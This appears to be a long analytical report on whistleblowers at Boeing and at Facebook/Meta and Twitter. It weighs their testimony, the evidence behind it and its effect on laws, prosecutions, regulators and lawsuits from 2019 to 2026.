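He could not prove that factory conditions had contributed to either crash, and he told Boeing's lawyers only that production mistakes "may have been made". At the hearing on December 11, 2019, he said that nobody had investigated why new angle-of-attack sensors had failed on both planes, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies On Unsafe Conditions At Boeing 737 Factory*. But the sensor that set off MCAS on the Lion Air plane's last flight was a refurbished part that a mechanic had installed the day before, so a factory defect could explain only why the original had needed replacing.

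Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that electrical problems dating from production had caused the false sensor readings on the Ethiopian plane. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and thought that an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor.

Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower* reported that Boeing called any link between the factory and the crashes "completely unfounded" and said no accident investigator had found one. Pierson wanted the FAA to order inspections of the sensors, and argued that the problems at Renton justified a temporary shutdown. Lawmakers pressed Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, to review the allegations thoroughly, according to FlightGlobal. Dickson promised to investigate, according to *Following Whistleblower Testimony, FAA Administrator Vows to Investigate Boeing* (2019) by Pierson's lawyers, Constantine Cannon. Five days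 after the hearing, Boeing announced that it would suspend MAX production because airlines still could not fly the plane and Boeing was accumulating aircraft it could not deliver, not because of Pierson's testimony.

### Curtis Ewbank's rejected safety system

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, studied past crashes to make new planes safer. Seven weeks after the Ethiopian crash, he filed an internal ethics complaint alleging that managers had blocked safety improvements to keep costs down, as Gates, Miletich and Kamb reported in *The Seattle Times*.

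One of these improvements was synthetic airspeed, a computer estimate of the plane's speed that pilots can compare with the usual instruments. The calculation uses satellite positioning, angle of attack and other data. If the estimate suddenly disappeared, pilots could suspect a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's 787 already had the system. According to the complaint, engineers proposed it for the MAX three times, and managers turned it down because of the cost and the possible effect on pilot training.

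The committee found documents that supported this account. In February 2013 a technical pilot wrote that making synthetic airspeed standard would "likely jeopardize" the goal of avoiding simulator training. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended adding the feature to the MAX at the next suitable software update. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, told Schaper (2019) of NPR that other internal emails raised similar concerns. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, said he first heard of the proposal from the press. He added that Boeing sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because the plane did not need them.

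It is less clear that the system would have prevented either crash. The committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian pilots had correctly diagnosed the problem and still could not save the plane.

Ewbank had resigned from Boeing in 2015 and returned in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020). On June 5, 2020, while still an employee, he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question Dickson. According to ThePrint, he wrote that Boeing had certified the MAX with "hand-waving and deception", and he called for an independent channel for engineers to raise safety concerns. Gates's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* reports that he also wanted design problems fixed before the plane flew again. The FAA cleared the MAX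 to fly that November with a redesigned MCAS that used both sensors, but without synthetic airspeed.

### Michael Collins and the FAA's overruled engineers

Michael Collins retired in July 2018 after more than 29 years as an engineer at the FAA, which regulates Boeing. In *Statement of G. Michael Collins*, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA managers had increasingly sided with manufacturers against the agency's specialists. He had not worked on the MAX's original certification, and his examples did not include MCAS.

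Collins's main example was the MAX's rudder. If an engine burst, the fragments might cut the rudder controls. Seven FAA specialists and the project's pilot objected to how Boeing proposed to meet the rule on this danger, but two managers approved it. After someone filed an internal safety report, a panel of FAA engineers and managers concluded that the approach did not comply. A four-member board that included Collins agreed with the panel. The responsible manager did not carry out the board's recommendations, replying that the office had followed existing rules and procedures. Collins counted at least 13 engineers, one pilot and four managers who had disagreed with the decision. He said Airbus had agreed to change a similar rudder design on its competing plane.

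The House committee had already found a comparable case, in which FAA managers overruled specialists on lightning protection for the 787. It had also obtained a draft FAA survey in which 49 percent of the employees who responded did not expect safety concerns to be addressed. Collins added a first-hand account of such a dispute. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, he submitted his statement on August 16, 2021, almost eight months after Congress changed the law.

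### The 2020 Act

President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on December 27, 2020, as part of a much larger spending law. Several of its provisions closely match the House committee's findings:

| Finding | Provision |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell key FAA offices that it had made MCAS more powerful | Manufacturers of airliners must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command |
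| The FAA had delegated certification work on MCAS to Boeing | The FAA may not delegate findings on new, critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react |
| Authorized representatives felt pressure and did not pass on concerns | Supervisors may not interfere with the representatives' work, and companies may not stop them from talking to the FAA |
| The FAA had excused the MAX from having a modern system for alerting pilots to faults | After two years, the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without one |
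| Employees feared retaliation | Whistleblower protection covers employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers |

A law passed in 2000 protected employees of airlines and their contractors but did not clearly cover manufacturers' employees. Under the 2020 Act, a Boeing employee who is punished for reporting a suspected safety violation to the company or the federal government has 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay. Cases can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint under the 2000 law in 2017. It was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

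In December 2022, Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification from the deadline for alerting systems. In return, Boeing had to add another check on angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to turn off false stall warnings, and to retrofit both to MAX planes already in service. The 2014 Boeing document had listed false stall warnings that pilots could not cancel as one of the problems synthetic airspeed would solve. Ewbank may deserve some credit for these changes, but European regulators had also been pressing for them.

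Congress would very probably have passed a law in 2020 without the named insiders. The disclosure rule addresses failures that the committee could document from Boeing's own records, and the Act has little to do with working conditions at Renton. The insiders' influence is clearest in the protections for authorized representatives, because a whistleblower supplied the survey that measured the pressure on those representatives. Pierson also widened the investigation, and without his emails the House report would have contained much less about the factory.

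### The criminal case before the door-plug accident

On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including about $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million.

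Prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. But the House committee thought management had encouraged Forkner to discourage simulator training, and noted that his team had received a company award after the FAA provisionally agreed not to require the training.

This case did not depend on insider testimony. Boeing gave prosecutors some of Forkner's most damaging messages in February 2019, before the second crash, but did not give them to Congress until October. In one 2016 message, he wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators.

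Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours. That September, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors about the MAX's safety after the crashes. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

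### The door plug and Sam Salehpour

On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an unused exit. Investigators found that workers at Renton had opened it for a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. The accident made Pierson's warning that employees at that factory were bypassing procedures look much more serious, though it did not prove him right about the earlier crashes.

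The Senate held two hearings on Boeing on April 17. At one, the Commerce Committee heard from members of an expert panel that the 2020 Act had created. The panel had reported in February that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. One member was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight. According to Fortune (2024), he said in prepared remarks that the blowout was no surprise and that Boeing was changing too slowly.

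Pierson and Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer who still worked at Boeing, testified at the other hearing, before the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Salehpour's allegations concerned the larger 787 and 777, not the MAX. He said workers had left gaps between sections of the 787's body larger than Boeing's limit of five-thousandths of an inch, and had used force to make parts appear to fit. He feared the stress would wear out the structure early. He also said he had seen workers jump on pieces of a 777 to line them up. When he objected, he said, managers excluded him from meetings, threatened him and moved him off the 787.

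Boeing said that it prohibited retaliation and that Salehpour's claims about the 787 were inaccurate. Its engineers told reporters that they had found no fatigue in a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, against a design life of 44,000. But Boeing had halted 787 deliveries for much of 2021 and 2022, partly because of gaps between body sections. Both sides therefore agreed that some planes had gaps but disagreed about whether the gaps were dangerous. Senators could not settle that by questioning Salehpour, because it required inspections and engineering data. The FAA said it was investigating.

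### The failed plea and the FAA's proposed fine

In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors had been reviewing Boeing's compliance since the door-plug accident, and they did not give Salehpour's allegations as the reason for their finding, although he had testified less than a month earlier. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to how it handled diversity in choosing an outside monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising Boeing.

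In May 2025, under President Trump, the department stopped seeking a conviction and agreed not to prosecute Boeing, which committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, compliance work and further compensation for the families. Many relatives objected because the company would avoid both a guilty plea and an independent monitor. In November O'Connor dismissed the case at the department's request, although he disagreed with the decision, according to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025). The families' lawyers turned to an appeals court.

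Private lawsuits over the MAX have had mixed results. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reported that investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems lost permission to sue as a group.

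The FAA addressed some of the insiders' concerns more directly than prosecutors had. After the door-plug accident, it capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations, many of them at Renton. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the rules so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The whistleblower's survey had documented this kind of pressure in 2016, and Congress had outlawed it in 2020.

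## Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents, 2021 to 2026

Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research while she was a product manager there. In 2021 she gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors. No federal agency had power over social media comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground Boeing's planes. The largest result came in August 2026, when the company, renamed Meta in October 2021, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over harm to young users. By then the House and Senate had not agreed on a children's online safety bill.

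### From internal research to the hearing

Haugen had worked on ranking and recommendation systems at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before she joined Facebook in 2019. She led product work on political misinformation and later on counterespionage. According to *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's official hearing record, she decided that the company needed outside pressure when, after the 2020 election, it broke up its Civic Integrity group, which had worked on election safety.

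Any Facebook employee could read much of the company's research, so Haugen could copy the work of teams she had never belonged to. She leaked the copies to the *Wall Street Journal*, which used them for a series called the "Facebook Files" (Fortune, 2021). The series began in mid-September 2021 without naming her. The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed complaints with the SEC on her behalf. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

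The senators were well prepared. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its senior Republican. They had sent Facebook questions in August about children on Instagram, which Facebook owns, and Blumenthal said the company had dodged their questions. On September 30 they questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, who said the leaked research was "not a bombshell". Blumenthal, who had helped lead the states' tobacco litigation as Connecticut's attorney general, compared Facebook's research to the files that had exposed the cigarette companies.

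Blumenthal's staff had also run their own test, opening an Instagram account in the name of a 13-year-old girl and following a few accounts about dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, he said, Instagram was recommending posts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury. Haugen replied that Facebook had run a milder version of the experiment, starting with healthy recipes, and had also ended up at pro-anorexia content. The staff's test was a rare kind of corroboration for a hearing because they had run it without help from Haugen or the company.

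### Safety concerns as securities complaints

The SEC can act when a public company misleads investors about something material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, but it does not judge whether a product is safe. Haugen's lawyers therefore had to turn her safety concerns into claims about what Facebook had told investors. Hendrix (2021) published the complaints, which accused the company of "material misrepresentations and omissions" on subjects including political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking.

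The five-page complaint about children contrasted internal survey results with testimony that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave Congress in March 2021, according to Just Security, which publishes legal analysis. Zuckerberg had said he did not believe the company's platform harmed children. The lawyers argued that such problems mattered to investors because they could reduce the company's value.

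Going to the SEC also gave Haugen some legal protection. Federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC from retaliation by their employers, and can reward them with a share of any large penalty. SEC rules also limit companies' use of confidentiality agreements against them. In written answers to senators, Haugen said that a bus driver or hospital worker who saw a danger to the public would find a phone number to call in the break room, but that she had known of nothing like that at Facebook. She also warned that employees of privately held companies seemed to lack protection, and urged Congress to cover them.

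The legal theory had weaknesses. Zuckerberg had testified about what he believed, and prosecutors had failed to build a perjury case on the tobacco executives' stated beliefs about nicotine. It was also unclear how much investors cared about the research. In February 2022 Haugen's side filed two more complaints, about misinformation on COVID-19 and climate change. According to Gizmodo, her side argued in one that some investors would not want to own a company that handled misinformation badly and then misdescribed its efforts. That reasoning could turn almost any ethical failing into a securities violation.

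The SEC appears to have taken no public enforcement action on any of these complaints. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into them and found too little to act on. Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on a similar theory in November 2021, on behalf of a state pension fund.

### The Instagram survey on body image

The most quoted sentence in the documents was the headline of a slide by Instagram's researchers: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Senators, journalists and Facebook all drew stronger conclusions from the survey behind it than the data supported.

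The researchers wanted to find out which of its users' problems Instagram should help with. They surveyed users aged 13 and over in six countries about 22 "hard life moments", such as loneliness, family stress and dissatisfaction with their bodies. They picked six of these at random for each person and asked, yes or no, whether the person had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who answered yes at least once then received follow-up questions about one of the problems they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

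This design meant that few respondents answered questions about any single problem. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up questions about body image, according to notes Facebook added to the slides before releasing them. Of these girls, 22 percent said Instagram had made them feel better about the problem and 45.5 percent said it had made no difference. The remaining third, fewer than 50 girls, said it had made things "a little" or "a lot" worse.

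Even in a random sample of 150, a result like this could easily reflect a true figure anywhere between 25 and 40 percent. The difference between "worse" and "better" could also have been chance. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not adjust for people who ignored the survey or for how it sorted respondents into topics.

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who already reported body image problems. This is an important correction, because if half of all girls had such problems, the figure for all girls would be about one in six. Facebook also pointed out that the survey had not measured cause and effect, because it had only asked girls to judge Instagram's influence for themselves. Girls may overestimate or underestimate how much the app affects their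 feelings about their bodies.

Both objections are sound, but Facebook overstated the Journal's error. The newspaper had described the slide as a summary of research on girls "who experience the issues", and Facebook's employees wrote the slide's blunt headline. Raychoudhury also used the survey to defend Instagram, noting that on 11 of 12 issues more girls said it had made things better than worse. Those answers have the same flaws, so they cannot show that Instagram helps girls.

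Outside research did not settle the matter. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that large, peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use had found few links with well-being, and called the results "mostly null". Haugen told the senators that a broad range of research linked social media to a higher risk of mental health problems.

The survey is better evidence of what people at Instagram knew. By November 2019 its researchers had told colleagues that some girls blamed the app for making them feel worse about their bodies, and had ranked body image among the problems that most needed attention. According to a separate set of slides quoted by the campaign group Fairplay, the platform worsened users' "downward spiral". Facebook published none of this. In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that research he had seen suggested the app's effect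 on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small", according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). That was close to Odgers's reading of the outside studies, so the survey alone does not prove that Mosseri was lying, though it does show that he left out findings parents might have wanted to know about.

### What Haugen knew firsthand

Haugen had no part in the Instagram research, and she said so several times. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, made the same point during the hearing, writing that she had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook". Blackburn read the message aloud and invited Stone to testify under oath.

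Stone was right about Haugen's job, but his objection mattered less because she had brought documents as well as her memories. Facebook itself had published two of the main slide decks on September 29, so nobody could dispute that they were real. Haugen's experience still helped her explain them. She had spent years working on systems that rank posts by how likely people are to click, comment or share, and she could describe how such a system might lead a teenager from recipes to extreme dieting.

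Her testimony mixed several kinds of evidence:

| Haugen's claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Her counterespionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about | Her own work |
| Most of her immediate colleagues left their team within six weeks, after losing faith in the reorganization | Her own work |
| Instagram's researchers found that some teenagers felt worse because of the app | Documents |
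| In April 2020 Zuckerberg declined to remove part of the ranking formula in countries at risk of violence if doing so reduced a key measure of user activity | Documents, including notes of a briefing |
| Employees' bonuses, which depended on that measure, explained the decision | A theory she formed with a Journal reporter |
| Facebook's software probably approved harmful advertisements aimed at teenagers without a person seeing them | Inference from documents about other software |

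Haugen usually made these distinctions herself. She told the committee that the point about bonuses was "just our interpretation", and she declined to guess how much Facebook earned from children. But nobody at the hearing had the job of catching mistakes, and some of the numbers changed as people repeated them.

The Journal had reported that among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas read out the percentages without saying that they applied only to teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, and asked whether they were accurate. Haugen answered that they accurately described the documents she had read. Raychoudhury had already explained that the teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram made up about 1 percent of everyone surveyed.

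Haugen also made an error. Facebook had said that eight in ten American teenagers in a survey reported that Instagram made them feel better about themselves or had no effect. When Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado mentioned the figure, she said it was shocking that 20 percent of users "could be facing serious mental health issues". The survey had found that these teenagers felt worse about themselves, which is much less severe than a serious mental health problem.

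### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, four months after the hearing. Its main provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, together with an update to children's privacy law. The House never voted on it, partly because some Republicans feared that platforms would censor lawful speech to comply with the duty.

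The duty of care still divides the two chambers. In June 2026 the House passed its own package without it, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the latest version of Blumenthal's bill on August 5. The bill still needed a vote in the full Senate and then an agreement with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

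There is some direct evidence that Haugen influenced the bill. Its two sponsors had led her hearing, where Blumenthal, who had worked on the subject for 10 or 15 years, told her she had been "a catalyst, I think, for change." Senators tend to praise witnesses they have invited, but these two did go on to introduce a bill.

Several senators had already written bills and asked Haugen to endorse them. She supported some of the proposals but had reservations about others. When Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed banning features that measure popularity, she told him that Facebook's research had found little benefit in hiding "likes" while comments remained. Another senator's bill might have let users choose between a chronological feed and one designed to hold their attention, and she worried that they would pick the more addictive one. She also opposed breaking up Facebook.

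Her own priorities were a specialized federal regulator, mandatory disclosure of internal research and data, and a change to Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. She wanted companies to lose that protection for their ranking decisions. *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021) presented her case to a House subcommittee in December 2021, but Congress has not adopted any of the three. In December 2022 it did authorize federal research on how media and technology affect children, through a bill that senators had introduced before she went public. When one of the bill's sponsors asked her opinion of it, she had said she was not qualified to judge its merits.

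### The states' lawsuits and the 2026 settlement

In May 2021, before they had heard of Haugen, 44 state attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook paused the project that September, after the Journal's articles appeared. Haugen told senators she would be amazed if it did not return within a year.

Her documents gave the states more to investigate. In November 2021 a bipartisan group of them announced an inquiry into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about the company's own research. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, also traces the states' federal lawsuit to that inquiry and to newspaper reports that began with the Journal's. No other outcome is as clearly connected to Haugen, but the connection is mainly through her documents, since the Journal had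 published its findings three weeks before she testified.

The joint suit that came to trial involved 29 states and dated from 2023. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states' courts. The states in the joint suit accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the dangers. They also said it violated federal privacy law by collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. These claims concerned Meta's own conduct, so Section 230 was easier to get around than if the states had sued over users' posts.

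Facebook often said that children lied about their age, but Haugen had testified that enough of them told the truth for the company to estimate how many users were too young. She said the company had looked back at when users joined and found that as many as 10 to 15 percent of 10-year-olds in some groups might have been on Facebook or Instagram.

Lawsuits also produced evidence that Haugen had not uncovered. In November 2025, a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the filing, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. An experiment of this kind can provide evidence of cause and effect, which the body image survey could not. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

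Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, where the state had sued separately and investigators had posed as children online, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties for violating consumer protection law. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

The 29 states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, according to AP's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). Mosseri had begun to testify, and the states expected to question Zuckerberg, when Meta settled on August 26. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, so the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone.

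The $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company also agreed to limit how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and give parents better controls. Some of these terms address problems that Haugen described. Meta also agreed to limit features such as "like" counts, but this may do little by itself if Facebook's research was right about comments.

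### British and European laws

Britain and the European Union had started work on laws for online platforms earlier than Congress. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of its Online Safety Bill in May 2021. Haugen spoke to a British parliamentary committee that October and to the European Parliament in November.

The committee quoted Haugen's evidence in its report on the British bill, which became law in October 2023. The European act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to give approved researchers access to data. She had asked Congress for similar requirements, but the Commission's original proposal already contained both. She gave supporters of the two laws a vivid example of why they were needed, but both would very likely have passed without her.

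### Research inside Meta after the leak

Haugen told senators that Facebook had one of the best research programs in the technology industry and praised its researchers for asking difficult questions. Her disclosures gave the company a reason to ask fewer of them, since any finding could be reported in the press or used in court. She proposed letting Facebook keep its research private for a year or 18 months and then requiring it to publish. Congress imposed a comparable rule on tobacco companies in 2009 but has not imposed one on social media companies.

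In October 2021 Facebook closed some of its internal discussion groups about safety to employees who did not work on safety. These restrictions would have made it much harder for Haugen, a product manager on the counterespionage team, to find the Instagram survey. Former Meta researchers told the Senate in 2025 that company lawyers had gone further and interfered with studies of risks to children, which Meta denied.

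## Twitter and Meta insiders after Haugen, 2022 to 2026

Haugen combined internal documents, newspaper coverage, complaints to a regulator and a hearing before senators who already wanted to act. Between 2022 and 2025, five more former insiders from Twitter and Meta testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee or its subcommittees, using some or all of the same methods. None of their testimony has clearly led Congress to pass a law, although one of them later became an important witness in the states' case against Meta.

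| Witness | Former job | Testimony | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peiter Zatko | Head of security at Twitter | September 2022 | Weak security and foreign agents |
| Arturo Béjar | Engineering director at Facebook, later a consultant to Instagram | November 2023 | Harm to teenagers on Instagram |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Director of global public policy at Facebook | April 2025 | Facebook's dealings with China |
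| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage | Researchers at Meta | September 2025 | Research on children in virtual reality |

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security

Twitter hired Zatko in November 2020, after teenage hackers broke into prominent accounts, and fired him in January 2022. IAPP reported that he complained to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Washington Post and CNN published his allegations that August. According to CJR's *Peiter Zatko, the Twitter whistleblower, goes to Washington* (2022), he accused executives, including chief executive Parag Agrawal, of misleading the board and regulators about security.

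Zatko told senators that Twitter's security was a decade behind industry standards. He also said that at least one Chinese intelligence agent had been on Twitter's payroll and that the company had knowingly let India place agents there, AP reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee posted his long written disclosure and exhibits with *Data Security at Risk* (2022). A month earlier, a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of secretly working for Saudi Arabia. The verdict showed that foreign infiltration was a real danger, but it did not confirm Zatko's claims about China and India. Twitter replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context.

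Zatko's complaint fit a regulator's existing powers better than Haugen's had. Since 2011 an FTC order had required Twitter to protect users' information and not to mislead them about its security. In May 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for breaking that order by using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. Zatko alleged that the company had also never complied with the order's security requirements. The FTC could have acted on that allegation without a new law, but no fine or suit based on his allegations appears to have followed.

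Elon Musk was trying to get out of an agreement to buy Twitter, and a Delaware judge let him add Zatko's claims to his defense. Shareholders approved the sale on the day Zatko testified, and Musk completed it six weeks later. He dismissed Agrawal and soon laid off about half the staff, so Twitter was no longer the same company Zatko had described. When the FTC questioned the new management about privacy and security, House Republicans published a report accusing the agency of harassing Musk.

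Zatko had at least been free to testify. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had settled with Twitter for about $7 million, and that the confidentiality terms let him speak to Congress and file whistleblower complaints with the government. He also appeared under subpoena (Hendrix, 2022).

### Arturo Béjar's survey of Instagram users

From 2009 to 2015, Béjar ran the group responsible for keeping Facebook's users safe, as he explained in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual advances on the platform.

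He and his colleagues created a recurring survey that asked people what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. About 238,000 users took part. The Record reported that 13 percent of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances that week.

Meta's published safety figures measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules. A message can be unwelcome to a 14-year-old without breaking a rule, and many users never report messages that do. Béjar told senators that Meta used carefully chosen figures to play down harm, according to ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*.

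Béjar's survey was stronger evidence than the body image survey Haugen disclosed, in which fewer than 150 girls answered the key question. Even if only one in 50 of his respondents was under 16, random error in the 13 percent figure would be about one percentage point either way. The survey asked about an event on Instagram, so teenagers did not have to judge whether the app had caused a feeling. But they decided for themselves what counted as a sexual advance, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. The figure does not separate an adult stranger's proposition from a classmate's crude remark.

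Béjar emailed his findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified. Like Ed Pierson's emails at Boeing, they proved that management had been warned. Meta answered that surveys like Béjar's had helped it design new features, such as warnings about potentially hurtful comments.

Béjar wanted Congress to make companies survey teenagers regularly and publish the results, but it has not done so. UPI (2023) reported that senators of both parties at his hearing promised a floor vote on social media bills by the end of 2023. The Senate did not vote on the Kids Online Safety Act until July 2024.

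Béjar also testified in court. In August 2026, as a witness for the states suing Meta, he said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to introduce safety features, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Just before the trial, Meta had asked the judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying, to penalize the states for allegedly failing to preserve evidence. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reported that the judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". Meta settled about a week after Béjar testified. The states also had years of company records, so it is impossible to say how much his testimony added to the pressure to settle.

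### Sarah Wynn-Williams on Facebook and China

Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and oversaw its China policy for part of her last year. In April 2024, a year before she testified, she filed a 78-page report with the SEC alleging that Facebook had offered the Chinese government access to user data, removed accounts in the United States at its request, and given Congress false testimony at least three times. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) quotes an internal document that warned of "user data responses that could lead to death, torture and incarceration" if Facebook entered China.

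Meta called her testimony false and correctly noted that it does not operate its services in China. Her main allegation, however, was about what Facebook had been willing to do to enter the country. Planning documents are good evidence of what employees proposed and which risks they saw, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg would finally have accepted, because Facebook never opened there. No regulator or prosecutor appears to have taken public action on her reports.

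### The arbitration over *Careless People*

Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement that forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta says she agreed in return for $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she had no real choice because she needed to keep her health insurance after nearly dying in childbirth, and the company owed her more than $300,000 in expenses.

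On March 7, 2025, four days before Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, was published in the United States, Meta asked for an emergency order. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without her. She alleges that Meta had sent the notice to an old email address it knew she did not use. Gowen granted the order the next day, ruling that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He had no power over the publishers, who had not signed her severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

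The order told Wynn-Williams to:

- make no disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments about Meta, its people, its products or her time there, except where the severance agreement allowed them;
- stop promoting the book;
- stop publishing or distributing it, as far as she controlled that;
- stop repeating or amplifying her earlier criticism;
- retract that criticism where she could.

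The ban on criticism applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. According to her complaint, the order made no finding about the book's contents. But Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, wrote that the order confirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published."

Meta is claiming $50,000 in damages for each alleged breach of the severance agreement. That often-repeated figure is not in the order, and no arbitrator had awarded it when she sued Meta in June 2026.

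Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to cancel the order, and on March 31 he refused. He suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because they might promote the book by repeating its contents. Nine days later she testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing, which is a formal proceeding rather than an informal discussion. Meta declined to say whether it would seek penalties for her testimony. According to her complaint, the penalties it requested the following year concerned festivals and other public events.

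A ban on informal talks can still badly damage an investigation, since committees rely on private conversations to learn which records to demand. Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* also reports that the order kept Wynn-Williams from engaging with the British Parliament at all. Philip Morris released Victor DeNoble from his secrecy agreement before he testified in 1994, but Meta has not released her.

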